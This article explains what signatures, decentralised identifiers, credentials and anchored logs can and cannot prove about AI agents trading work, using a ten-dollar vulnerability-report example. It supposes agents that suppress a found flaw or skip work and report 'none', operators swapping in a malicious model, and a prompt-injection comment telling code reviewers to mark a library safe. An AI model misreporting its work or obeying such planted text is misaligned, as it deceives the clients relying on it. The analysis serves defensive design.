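# Cryptographic trust and signed records in decentralised AI networks: what they can and cannot guarantee

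## Why AI agents that do not know each other keep signed records

In a decentralised AI network, AI agents or models belonging to many unrelated owners trade work under shared rules, and no single owner decides who may join. An agent is a software system built on an AI model that takes on tasks, calls tools such as a search engine or a payment service, and deals with other agents. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and controls its secret keys. Decentralised networks include the agents listed under ERC-8004, a set of public registries of agent identity and client feedback, and Bittensor, where participants score the output of AI models and the scores determine pay. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), agents in these networks must find one another, judge one another's reliability and do business without any earlier relationship. They keep signed records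 of who asked for what, who delivered it and who paid, largely because they have few other grounds for trust.

Agents inside one company have little need for signed records. The company issues their accounts, keeps the logs and can switch off an agent that fails, and an online platform does much the same for the sellers it admits. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that when agents of different owners deal with each other directly, they cannot count on a common identity provider, authorisation policy, audit procedure, reputation system or means of settling payment. One agent's output may also become another agent's instruction or evidence, so an error that a single owner could have contained can spread through the network.

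AI agents that do not know each other cannot easily rely on contracts. Trade between strangers depends on property, contract and agency law, which in turn depend on registration. A firm registers with a state so that it can sue and be sued, which makes others willing to deal with it. According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), no such registration exists for AI agents. Agents are also not legal persons, so *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a scheme in which an agent's agreements bind the people or companies responsible for the agent. A registrar would hold their identities, and the agent itself would show counterparties who is responsible for it. But *An Economy of AI Agents* points out that the law seldom holds people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control, and users are giving agents increasingly general instructions (the paper's example is "go make $1 million").

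The sums are also too small to justify going to court. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) repeats one marketplace's own count of 69,000 bots and 165 million transactions worth 50 million dollars in total, or about 30 cents per transaction.

### A ten-dollar report

Suppose a company is about to install a software library. Its agent, the client, hires another agent for 10 dollars to report whether version 4.2 of the library has known vulnerabilities, meaning published security flaws. The hired agent subcontracts part of the work to a search agent, which looks through public vulnerability databases, and part to a code-analysis agent, which compares the library's source code with known flawed patterns. Each of the four agents has a different operator. The subcontractors return signed results, and the hired agent combines them, signs a report with the answer "none" and collects its fee. The report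 is false, because one of the databases lists a flaw in version 4.2.

The client cannot tell from the report where things went wrong. The search agent may have missed the entry or answered "nothing found" without searching, or the hired agent may have seen the entry and left it out. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which whoever delegates a task depends on someone who may have other aims and who knows more about how the work went. An agent that earns the same 10 dollars however carefully it searches has a reason to be careless.

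Subcontracting makes this worse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes a chain in which agent A hires B and B hires C. A has an agreement only with B, and B may not want A to know who its supplier is. The paper proposes that B monitor C and send A a signed summary of C's performance. Since A cannot watch C, it watches how well B monitors. This works only as far as A can trust B's checking, so the paper suggests that an outside party certify B's monitoring process. In the library case, the client would learn from a signed summary what the hired agent claims about its subcontractors, but would still need some reason to believe the claim.

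### Hashes, signatures, commitments, ledgers and smart contracts

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing "4.2" to "4.3" in the report produces a completely different hash. Because there are more possible files than hashes, some files must share one, but finding such a pair would take about 2^128 attempts by the best known general method, which is infeasible. A client that has kept only the hash can therefore check years later whether a copy of the report is the one it received.

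A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a message and that anyone can check. It involves three operations:

- *Generate keys.* The signer produces a secret key *sk*, which it keeps, and a matching public key *pk*, which it gives out.
- *Sign.* From *sk* and a message *m* (in practice usually the hash of a longer document) the signer computes a signature σ.
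- *Verify.* Anyone with *pk*, *m* and σ runs a test that accepts or rejects.

Cryptographers define the standard guarantee, called existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack, by a game. An attacker receives the public key and can ask the signer to sign as many messages as it chooses. It wins if it then produces a valid signature on a message the signer never signed. A scheme is secure if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of winning. In the library case, someone who has collected thousands of the hired agent's signed reports still has only a negligible chance of forging another. The guarantee assumes that the secret key has stayed secret.

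A commitment is a published value that fixes some data now so that its owner can reveal the data later. A common form is *c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*), the hash of a random string *r* joined to the message *m*. The owner publishes *c* and later reveals *r* and *m* so that others can recompute the hash. The owner cannot switch to a different *m*, because that would require finding two inputs with the same hash. The random string stops others from guessing the message when there are few possible answers. If the hired agent published the plain hash of "none", anyone could hash the word, compare the two hashes, and learn the finding before paying for it.

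A ledger is an append-only list of records that many computers keep in agreement, and a blockchain is one kind. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) compares a blockchain to a public bulletin board on which every reader sees the same finalised entries, and a valid entry eventually appears even if some of the computers try to block it. The drawbacks are that entries are public by default and that users pay fees that make heavy computation impractical, because every computer that maintains the board repeats every computation. So an agent would typically post the hash of a report on the board but store the report itself elsewhere, and it would certainly run any AI model elsewhere.

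A smart contract is a program stored on a ledger that moves funds or changes records when its conditions are met. The client could lock its 10 dollars in one that pays out as soon as it receives a report that names version 4.2, has the hired agent's valid signature and meets the deadline. The contract can check all of these conditions, but a false report of "none" would meet them as easily as a true finding.

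### Six questions about one report

Even with these tools, the client has a report that is properly signed and recorded but wrong. Whether the client should have trusted it is more than one question.

1. *Who signed it?* The signature verifies under the hired agent's public key, so someone with the matching secret key signed.
2. *Has anyone altered it since?* Verification would fail if a single character had changed.
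3. *When did it exist?* If the hash went on a ledger at noon, the report existed by noon. It may have existed long before, which matters here, since a library with no known flaws on Monday can have one on Tuesday.
4. *Which computation produced it?* The client would like to know the model, the instructions, the tools and the databases. A signature on the text gives none of this, though proofs of computation can show that a particular program produced a particular output.
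5. *Is it correct?* The answer depends on the ground truth, the state of affairs as someone could establish it independently of the agents who report on it. In this case the ground truth is the entry in the database.
6. *Did its author believe it?* That depends on what the hired agent had concluded when it wrote "none".

How hard a report is to check depends on what it says. If the hired agent had reported a flaw and given the reference number of its database entry, the client could have looked it up in a minute. To confirm "none", the client has to repeat the search. Tomašev and colleagues treat verifiability as a property of the task. A mathematical proof or formally verified code can be delegated with almost no trust, whereas open-ended research requires either a trusted worker or expensive oversight. For the library report, verifiability also depends on the answer, and "none", the easiest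 answer to give without doing any work, is also the harder one to check.

Correctness also differs from honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which introduces a test for lying in language models, defines accuracy as whether a model's beliefs match the ground truth and honesty as whether its statements match its beliefs. It warns that developers often mistake measurements of accuracy for measurements of honesty. For software, "belief" can simply mean the answer the system would give if its answer had no consequences.

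If version 4.2 in the hired agent example does have the flaw, a report that it has none is wrong, but it could still be honest if the search agent overlooked the entry and the hired agent passed on what it had been told. The report is dishonest if the hired agent saw the entry and suppressed it, perhaps because clients come back to agents that deliver good news. An agent could also find nothing and report a flaw anyway in the hope of selling a repair, in which case its dishonest report would be correct by luck.

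A false report made by mistake can be identical to a deliberate lie, with an equally valid signature, so a reader cannot distinguish them from the report alone. Earlier records in the chain help somewhat. If the search agent's signed result lists the flaw and the hired agent reported "none", anyone who holds both documents can see the contradiction, but not whether the hired agent lied or failed to read the result it had bought.

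A good track record is also weaker evidence than it might seem. Suppose nine in ten library versions have no known flaw. An agent that always answers "none" without checking will be right in 90% of its signed reports.

### What advocates expect of signed records

Those who favour blockchains for this purpose start from the institutional support that agents lack. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that machine agents have no inherent legal status and, without a legal entity to sponsor them, cannot use traditional financial services or enter binding agreements, so they need their own economic infrastructure, built on a blockchain. Zhu and colleagues even write that the lack of accountability among open agents "unequivocally necessitates" joining them to distributed ledgers. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the blockchain as trust infrastructure, built on verifiable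 computation, that gives agents identities, bounded permissions, a way to execute their users' intentions and a means of payment.

The claim that agents need a blockchain because they have no legal status is disputable. Agents have operators, most of whom can open a bank account, and Allen and colleagues note that AI agents already use centralised financial services through ordinary software interfaces. Xia and colleagues also concede that, although a simple rule-based bot can be formally verified against its specification, current proof systems cannot do the same for a language model with 13 billion parameters. Verifying what agents do therefore gets harder as they become more capable.

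The economic case is more specific. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two pairs of quantities for each task: the cost *c_A* of having an AI do it against the human wage *w*, and the cost *c_H* of verifying the result against the budget *B* that is available for checking. Where *c_A* < *w* but *c_H* ≥ *B*, the work is cheap to automate and too expensive to check. Buyers then cannot tell careful output from reckless output, and cheap unaudited work crowds out the rest, as in the classic "market for lemons" in used cars. Part of *c_H* is the cost of finding out how the work came about: which model, tools and data went into it, and who approved it. If signatures, tamper-evident logs and attestations push *c_H* below *B*, buyers can afford to check work that they previously had to take on faith. Catalini and his co-authors conclude that buyers will pay more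 for it, and they call the difference the provenance premium:

*P*(π = 1) > *P*(π = 0),

where *P* is the price and π = 1 marks work that carries a credible signal of its origin.

This is a prediction from a model, and it depends on which part of the checking cost is large. Suppose, using invented figures for the library report, that the client will spend at most 3 dollars on checking. Tracing the sources costs 5 dollars by hand or 50 cents with signed receipts, and reading over the findings costs another 2 dollars. The receipts then cut the total from 7 dollars to 2.50, so the client checks. But if confirming "none" means repeating the search for 8 dollars, the total stays far above the budget however good the receipts are.

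In the economics of lemons markets, a signal separates good sellers from bad ones when it costs the bad ones more to send. Signing a report costs almost nothing, and no more for a careless agent than for a careful one, so a signature alone does not separate the two. Catalini and colleagues describe the origin of the work ("human-made", "from X") as costly to fake, but proof of origin should raise the price only where buyers already have some reason to think well of X, or where X has something to lose. Their proposals pair provenance with strict liability and mandatory insurance, which would give X something to lose.

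### A record of origin is not evidence of behaviour

The main doubt comes from people who work on blockchains. Allen and colleagues write that a ledger provides "integrity of claims, not verification of their truth". If someone enters a wrong classification, the ledger preserves the error permanently. They illustrate this with C2PA, an industry standard under which cameras and editing programs attach signed statements of origin to images. A user can display an AI-generated picture on a good monitor and photograph it with a compliant camera. The resulting file carries valid credentials as an authentic photograph, which is true in the narrow sense that the camera did photograph the monitor.

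They apply the same reasoning to AI outputs. A ledger entry stating that model X received input Y and returned Z does not by itself prove that the model ran. Even with further proof that it ran, a reader would not know whether X's answers deserve trust. Zhu and colleagues, though enthusiastic, agree that a blockchain cannot determine whether a model's reasoning is correct or whether the information it retrieved is true.

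Some designers of signed records make only limited claims about what the records can prove. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes records that can be used to answer two questions after something has gone wrong: which operator released the exact bytes in question, and whether the party above that operator in the chain had authorised the delegation. The paper calls these "post-incident evidence questions, not claims about agent behavior".

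Such evidence could still improve behaviour indirectly. When the client's security team finds the flaw in version 4.2, the hired agent cannot plausibly deny having written "none", and the client can withhold future work, publish a complaint or claim against a deposit. An agent that expects this has a reason to search properly. The strength of that reason depends on how often anyone discovers a false "none", and on whether the hired agent's operator can drop its key and return the next day under a new one.

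## What an agent's signature proves about its sender

Suppose the client discovers the flaw in version 4.2 and wants its 10 dollars back. The signature on the false report gives it only a public key. To claim the refund, it has to find out which agent uses the key, which operator runs the agent, and which legal person (a human being or a registered company) answers for what the operator does. Cryptography secures only the connection between the signature and the key. The other connections depend on registries, third parties who vouch for someone, and the law.

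### From a signature to an identifier

A valid signature identifies the right sender only if the client has the right public key. An attacker who persuades the client that the attacker's key belongs to the hired agent can sign reports in that agent's name without having to forge its signature. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, acknowledges in *Controller Documents 1.0* (2024) that it is hard to get public keys, and news of their revocation, to the people who need them.

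Many agents do not sign at all. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, report that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. An API key is a secret string that an agent sends with each request. The receiving service and every agent that shares the key can see it, so any of them could have made a given request. A signer never sends its secret key to anyone, so its signature can serve as evidence to a third party.

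A decentralised identifier (DID) connects a key to a lasting name. Sporny, Longley and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1*, define it as a text string in three parts, such as did:example:hired-agent. The first part is always "did", the second names a method (the rules for creating, looking up, changing and deactivating such identifiers), and the third is unique within that method. Looking up the DID returns a DID document, which typically lists public keys. The DID's controller is whoever can change the document. The document is usually stored in a registry, which may be a ledger or an ordinary database.

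The hired agent's operator can therefore replace a key and keep the name. To verify a report, the client looks up the DID, takes the key from the DID document and uses it to check the signature. For a report signed last year, the client needs the document as it stood at the time, since the operator may have changed keys since then. The link between the name and the key holds as long as the registry returns the right document and only the rightful controller can change it. An intruder who gains the controller's powers can add their own key and remove the owner's.

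A DID does not reveal who its controller is. Under the standard, the controller determines what the DID refers to, and anyone can have as many DIDs as they like. Sporny and colleagues intend this partly to protect privacy, since a company may not want all its suppliers to recognise it under one name. It also lets an operator with a bad record create a new DID in seconds.

### Who vouches for the identifier

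Someone else therefore has to confirm who runs the agent, usually with a verifiable credential, a set of claims about a subject that an issuer has signed. W3C adopted the current standard, *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*, in May 2025. An auditor could state in a credential that a particular company operates did:example:hired-agent. The agent keeps the credential and shows it to clients, who check the auditor's signature.

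A careless or corrupt auditor can sign a false claim as validly as a true one. In a 2024 draft of the same standard, W3C cautions that the verifiability of a credential "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein" and expects verifiers to apply their own rules before relying on it. Instead of asking who runs the agent, the client must now ask who the auditor is and what it checked. That helps if there are a few well-known auditors and thousands of unknown agents, but not if anyone can set up as an auditor.

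### Fifty dollars until Friday

Credentials can also carry authority. Suppose the client company lets its agent buy security reports for up to 50 dollars in total until Friday. At a webinar in November 2026, which Biometric Update's *World Bank, ITU* covers, the World Bank specialist Marie Eichholtzer listed what any such grant should record. Applied to the client's agent, her list gives a credential like this:

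| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Principal (on whose behalf) | The client company |
| Grantor | The company's head of purchasing |
| Actor | The client's agent, under its own DID |
| Permitted acts and limits | Buying security reports, 50 dollars in total |
| Individual or joint | The agent may act alone |
| Validity and status | Monday to Friday, 5 p.m.; address of the revocation list |
| Further delegation | Not allowed |

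On Wednesday the agent orders the 10-dollar report and attaches the credential. Before it starts work, the seller (the hired agent) makes five checks.

1. *Issuer.* It looks up the DID that issued the credential, verifies the signature, and decides whether it has reason to believe that the DID is the company's and that the head of purchasing may commit the company.
2. *Presenter.* It sends a random number, which the client's agent signs together with the order. Without this step, anyone who had once seen the credential could attach a copy.
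3. *Scope.* The order is for a security report and costs less than 50 dollars.
4. *Expiry.* It is not yet Friday evening.
5. *Revocation.* The credential does not appear on the company's revocation list.

An order that passes all five checks can still exceed the mandate. The 50-dollar limit applies to the sum of all orders, but each seller sees only its own. If six sellers each accept an order for 10 dollars, every check succeeds and the agent has spent 60. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, addresses this problem in a working paper, *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026). The paper distinguishes a mandate's document, which stays fixed, from its state, meaning how much of the limit the agent has used and whether the grantor has withdrawn the mandate. Card payments include a check of available funds at each purchase. On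 open payment networks, no single intermediary keeps a running total, so the company would have to set one up, for instance by locking 50 dollars in a smart contract and making the agent pay from it.

A seller can miss a revocation if its information is out of date. If it downloads the revocation list every hour on the hour, it will accept an order at 12:50 even if the company withdrew the mandate at 12:05. Checking more often takes more server time. GLEIF estimates that a chain of four credentials takes about a millisecond to verify when the verifier already has the key and revocation data, and several seconds when it must fetch everything anew. Verifying some 28 million consumer purchases a day would take less than one server working all day in the first case and thousands in the second.

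### Extending company identifiers to agents

Eichholtzer also rated how well existing infrastructure supports each step. Support is strong for authenticating the person who approves an action, partial for establishing on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak for proving that someone may represent a company. Infrastructure for confirming that a specific action falls within the agent's authority is still "to be built".

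GLEIF's proposal is an attempt to build it. A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a code that identifies one organisation, and according to Kech (2026), in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, more than 3.4 million entities have one. Kech, who is GLEIF's chief executive, observes that a hardware key can show that an agent is running on a certain device, but not that it represents a licensed importer in Rotterdam. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a set of credentials that already ties an organisation's LEI to named people and their roles. The working paper would add an Agent Mandate Credential below them:

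- An issuer that GLEIF has qualified gives the company a credential for its LEI.
- The company's chief financial officer holds a credential for that role.
- The officer issues the mandate to the agent. It specifies the permitted actions, transaction limits, counterparties and period. The agent's identifier is itself a branch of the officer's own, so the agent has a responsible human from the moment it gets a name.

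In GLEIF's example, the officer authorises a treasury agent to exchange currencies up to a set amount. The agent sends its payment provider an instruction and the whole chain of credentials. The provider verifies each credential, confirms that the mandate is still in force and covers the transaction, then pays. The agent never holds the company's bank login, and it signs a record of each action for later audits.

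If the client in the library case used this scheme, a seller could trace the 50-dollar mandate to a named officer of an identifiable company. But the scheme is a proposal, and GLEIF does not present it as its official position. Nobody has defined the credential's exact format, and payment providers have no common interface for checking it. GLEIF also leaves open whether an agent may pass its mandate on to sub-agents, as the hired agent would need to do with its two subcontractors. An individual who runs an agent from home has no LEI to start from. *AGTP-LEI* (Hood, 2026), a draft protocol for carrying such credentials, lists the unavailability of GLEIF's lookup service among its security considerations. GLEIF also has an interest in whether agents need such a chain of credentials, because it would be the root of that chain.

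Knowing which legal person is behind an agent does not settle what that person owes. Kech argues that the law of liability is mostly mature and that only the proof is missing. Otsuka and colleagues counter that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate. For a 10-dollar order within the agent's spending limit, Kech is probably right, because the company authorised the purchase and would struggle to prove otherwise. If the agent exceeds the limit by signing up for a 5,000-dollar subscription, the company will reply that the seller could have read the limit in the credential. GLEIF concedes that its scheme can prove what a company authorised in advance but cannot determine how a court will interpret that authorisation.

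### The same key with a different model

Even a complete chain from a signature to a legal person does not identify the AI model. The signature identifies a key, and the operator can replace the model, instructions or tools without changing the key. An AI developer raised this problem in the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, the proposal for shared registries of agents. The developer objected that neither ERC-8004 nor Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, makes the underlying language model part of the agent's signature, although agents can behave very differently depending on the model. Someone replied that services which depend on a particular model should have validators re-run the work or use attestation of the running program, and that everyone else could "simply rely on reputation".

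Reputation is a weak answer to this objection, because it attaches to the same key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator who registers a valid DID, earns a high reputation with a good model and then secretly switches to a malicious one. The hired agent's operator might also switch without malice, to a model that costs less to run, and clients would go on paying on the strength of the old model's record.

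Publishing a hash of the model in the DID document would not prevent this, since the operator can leave the old hash in place and run a different model. Even a truthful hash would cover only the model. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model from the configured agent, meaning the instructions, tools and access rights around the model, and place most identity-related weaknesses in the configured agent. An operator could add "keep searches short" to the instructions without changing the model or its hash.

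Ramil and colleagues propose comparing the agent's measured performance over time with what its declared model should produce. This may catch large changes, but the same model can give different answers to the same question, so small changes are hard to distinguish from chance variation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a client tests the hired agent on 20 library versions with known flaws. The old model misses 5% of flaws and the new one 15%, so expected misses rise from one to three. But the old model would miss three or more in about 8% of such tests. At 10 dollars a report, the test would cost the client 200 dollars and still leave some doubt about whether the model had changed.

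### Stolen keys and misled agents

A thief who copies the hired agent's secret key can sign reports that pass all the same tests as the real ones. An agent that signs without human help has to keep its key accessible to an online machine, where an intruder may get at it. If a cloud company hosts the agent, that company may hold the key too. GLEIF notes that the choice of host therefore affects who could be compromised or legally compelled.

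Revoking a stolen key limits the damage but does not separate the operator's signatures from the thief's. If the theft happens on Monday and the operator notices on Thursday, revoking the key from Thursday leaves the thief's earlier reports valid, while revoking it from Monday also invalidates the operator's own reports from those days. The thief can backdate new reports too, so a verifier needs independent evidence of when each report existed. An operator who regrets a genuine report can claim that someone stole the key, and clients may have no quick way to disprove it.

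Some counterparties do not check an agent's identity at all. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* cites a test by the security company DataDome in which about 80% of websites let through agents with spoofed identities.

An attacker who can influence what an agent reads can get it to sign a false result without stealing its key. Language models take in instructions and data as the same kind of text, so hostile text in a document can redirect them, an attack known as prompt injection. The developer of a flawed library could put a comment in the source code telling automated reviewers to record the version as safe. If the code-analysis agent follows that instruction, it signs a false result with its own key, and the signature is genuine.

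Biometric Update's *Indicio* describes a hypothetical case from a company that sells identity software. A traveller named Sarah lets her household's AI assistant track fares, and one night it redeems 120,000 of her frequent-flyer miles. If the assistant signed with its own key, the airline would know which agent acted, but not whether the order came from Sarah, her husband or someone who had hijacked the assistant.

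With a narrow mandate, an attacker who misleads the client's agent can waste at most 50 dollars by Friday, provided somebody tracks the total spent. GLEIF describes a design by the security company Terminal 3 that goes further and treats the model as untrusted. The model plans, while a separate program on secured hardware holds the keys, applies the limits and signs. Hostile text then cannot make the model reveal a key, because the model does not have one. But an attacker could still get the agent to buy five useless reports at 10 dollars each, because those purchases would satisfy the limits.

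### When blame deters

A signature still lets clients assign blame for a false report, but the prospect of blame keeps operators careful only if they have enough to lose. Let *s* be the amount an operator saves by skipping the search, *q* the chance that a client later exposes the resulting report as false, and *L* the loss to the operator when that happens. Skipping the search is unprofitable only if

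*q* × *L* > *s*.

Suppose a proper search costs the hired agent 4 of its 10 dollars, one library version in ten has a known flaw, and clients discover half of all false reports of "none". Then *q* is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and *L* has to exceed 4 / 0.05 = 80 dollars. If the operator can create a new DID for free and clients hire newcomers as readily as established agents, *L* is close to zero and the signature deters nobody. If newcomers have to charge 3 dollars less for their first 30 reports, abandoning an identity costs 90 dollars, which is just enough. An operator who has built up several identities in advance (Sybil identities) can avoid most of that cost.

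Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid DIDs and copy models at negligible cost, so they tie each agent to collateral and, for a limited time, to a responsible human. A vLEI would raise *L* differently, because a company that trades under its own name risks refund claims and the loss of its other business, which will usually be worth far more than 80 dollars. A vLEI would not stop someone who registers a company for a single large fraud and then leaves it with no assets.

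The blame must also fall on whoever made the decision. When a thief or a hostile document causes the false report, the operator bears the loss. This gives operators a reason to guard their keys and restrict what their agents can do, but it does not deter the attacker.

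## Tamper-evident logs and ledgers as a record of provenance

A thief can backdate reports signed with a stolen key, so clients need evidence of the signing time that does not come from the signer. The client also needs records of the steps behind the report to find out how the hired agent arrived at "none". A tamper-evident log can supply some of both. It contains receipts, which are signed records of single actions, and hashes that expose later changes to them. The operator posts a short fingerprint of the whole log on a ledger it does not control.

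### A receipt for each action

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, specifies a receipt with six required fields. For the search agent's query to a vulnerability database, they might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Agent | Identifier derived from the agent's access token |
| Action | Database query |
| Input hash | SHA-256 of the query about version 4.2 |
| Output hash | SHA-256 of the database's answer |
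| Result | "Success" (the alternatives are "error" and "denied") |
| Time | Tuesday, 10:02 |

The signed receipt is 467 bytes regardless of the length of the query and answer, because it contains only their hashes. Nobody can recover the originals from the receipt, so someone has to keep them. "Success" means that the database answered, not that the query was a good one.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log that records, for each action, what the model proposed, which policy checks the action passed, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources used, the code versions, and who delegated the task. The log omits the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it, and so offers little evidence of what an agent believed when it wrote a report.

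A receipt can be useless if it omits details. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a call to a database but not the query or the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action. In the library case, the client could not tell from such a log whether the search agent had looked up version 4.1 by mistake.

The parties must also agree on an exact format. If two programs write the same receipt with its fields in different orders, the hashes differ and a genuine record looks forged.

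### Chains and trees

Suppose the work on the library report produces eight receipts. In a hash chain, each receipt contains the hash of the one before it. If someone changes receipt 3, its hash no longer matches the value in receipt 4. To hide the change, they have to rewrite receipts 4 to 8 as well. Only someone with the signing key, such as the operator, can do this. The chain does not protect the last receipt, because no later receipt contains its hash.

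A long chain is also slow to check. To show that receipt 3 belongs to a chain of a million, its holder would have to supply nearly all the later ones. A Merkle tree needs far less. It hashes the receipts in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, the root:

```
                          root
              h1234                   h5678
         h12         h34         h56         h78
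       h1   h2     h3   h4     h5   h6     h7   h8
```

Here h3 is the hash of receipt 3, h34 is the hash of h3 joined to h4, and so on. To prove that the tree includes receipt 3, its holder hands over the receipt and three sibling hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The verifier, who already knows the root, makes four calculations:

1. h3 = H(receipt 3)
2. h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
3. h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34)
4. root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)

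If the result equals the known root, receipt 3 was among the eight. A forger would need a different receipt that leads to the same root, which means finding two inputs with the same hash. The verifier sees only a few hashes derived from the other receipts. Doubling the number of receipts adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for one of about a million receipts (2^20 = 1,048,576) needs twenty hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

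### Anchoring the root

Getting the root from the operator does not protect a verifier, because an operator that rewrites its receipts can also compute a new root. The operator therefore has to publish the root somewhere it cannot change it later, which is called anchoring. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), which introduced practical ways to make documents hard to backdate or forward-date. Later developments include timestamping authorities, which issue signed tokens of the time, and Certificate Transparency, a public Merkle-tree log of the certificates that identify websites. A ledger can serve the same purpose without a single institution in charge, but its independence depends on who controls its block producers.

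Bindschaedler and his co-authors close a batch after every 100 actions, compute the batch's Merkle root *M_t*, and post

*R_t* = H(*M_t* ‖ *R_{t−1}*).

Each posted value depends on the one before, so nobody can remove a whole batch unnoticed. Recording each action took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. Based on 100 transactions on a test network, assumed fees and an assumed currency price, anchoring 100,000 actions would cost 2.30 dollars on a second-layer network (a cheaper ledger that settles on Ethereum) and 6,885 dollars on Ethereum itself. If the library report takes twenty receipts, anchoring them on the cheaper network would add about a twentieth of a cent to its price.

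Until a batch closes, an intruder can still alter the receipts in it. At one action per second, a batch of 100 stays open for 100 seconds. Batches of ten cut this to ten seconds but raise the cost for 100,000 actions to about 23 dollars.

The same researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 actions at ten positions and measured how often a verifier noticed:

| Tampering | Hash chain only | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and anchored root |
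|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show different histories to different people | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone did not detect changes to the final entry. Only the anchored root detected when an operator had two histories, because each history was internally consistent. These rates follow almost directly from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

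A public ledger is not always the best place for the root. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and a timestamping authority may be simpler and cheaper when the parties agree in advance to trust it. They recommend a ledger for disputes between parties with no such agreement. Even then, the parties need to know beforehand which ledger account belongs to the operator. Otherwise the operator could anchor two histories under two accounts and later produce whichever suited it.

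### The Black Box design

Brömme's working paper of September 2026 applies anchoring to an organisation whose agents can use its tools, documents and communication channels. The threat model includes people or agents who alter logs after an incident, communicate over unauthorised channels or forge records of tool calls. It also covers unclear human approvals and actions that differ from what a human approved. The design lets an investigator check whether a surviving record still matches the hash the organisation anchored at the time, but it prevents none of these threats.

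The software captures an event, converts it to a standard format, hashes it and anchors the hash. It then issues a certificate that links the hash to details such as the type of event and the time. Messages and documents stay in the organisation's own storage, and only hashes go on the ledger. Brömme would anchor high-impact events, such as human approvals, privilege changes and data transfers, individually or immediately, and routine messages in periodic Merkle batches.

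In the paper's example, one agent detects a suspicious cloud setting and another recommends a fix. A human analyst approves it, a third agent carries it out, and a fourth checks the result. The organisation anchors the finding, the handover between agents, the recommendation, the approval, the parameters of the command, and the resulting state. If someone later edits the approval to cover a different command, its hash will no longer match the anchored one.

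It is harder to establish whether the approval came before the command. Fees and network delays can affect the order in which entries reach a ledger, so the design adds a gateway that numbers the events and links each to the one before it. This preserves the order the gateway declared, which is only as reliable as the gateway.

Brömme presents no measurements of performance or security, and concedes that a compromised logging system could suppress a real message and anchor a harmless substitute, whose hash would still verify. Splitting the signing key among several components may not help if an intruder controls the environment where they all run.

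### Signed manifests for media files

C2PA, the signing standard for cameras and editing programs, applies the same idea to pictures, video and other media. Its signed manifest, also known as content credentials, binds a file to its origin and edit history, as Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*. The manifest includes a hash of the content so that nobody can move it to another picture.

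But anyone can strip the manifest from a file, so some projects post a hash of the credentials on a ledger, and the video generator Everlyn anchors a hash of every video it produces. Allen and colleagues point out that this link also breaks if someone modifies the file so that it no longer matches the record. Most media never had credentials, so their absence is not evidence that a file is fake. Credentials also don't prove that a human made the content, as the photograph of the monitor showed.

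### What anchoring establishes

Anchoring gives a client good evidence that nobody has altered the receipts (integrity) and that they existed by a certain date, but very little evidence that none are missing (completeness) or that they are true.

*AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing networks of agents, sets out the assumptions behind the evidence of integrity. It assumes that attackers cannot forge signatures or find a second input with the same hash, and that the operator published a commitment to the batch before the attack. Keys must also stay with their owners for a signature to identify the right party. An insider who signs a false entry with a valid key does not violate integrity, and the entry will still verify.

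The log's date is useful when someone steals a key. Figuera's protocol uses the time a public log added a receipt, not the time written in the receipt, to determine whether the receipt predates the key's revocation. If a thief copies the hired agent's key on Monday and the operator revokes it as of that day, the thief can write Sunday's date on a report but cannot make the log show that the report was added on Sunday. The operator's reports that entered the log before Monday remain valid.

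A receipt may be older than its log entry, but its author can limit the gap by including a value nobody could have known earlier, such as the hash of the ledger's newest block. The receipt must then have been written after that block, but the search could still be older, because an agent could copy last month's result into a new receipt.

### Actions that nobody logged

Tamper evidence does not expose an action for which the operator never wrote a receipt, because there is no record to alter or delete. Bindschaedler and his co-authors explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because their recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

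Suppose the hired agent claims that it passed on every database result it received. It may have run a single search, found nothing and logged the result. Or it may have run a second search that found the flaw, but logged and passed on only the first result. The log can be identical in both cases, including the signatures, the chain and the anchored root, so nobody can tell from the log alone whether the claim is true.

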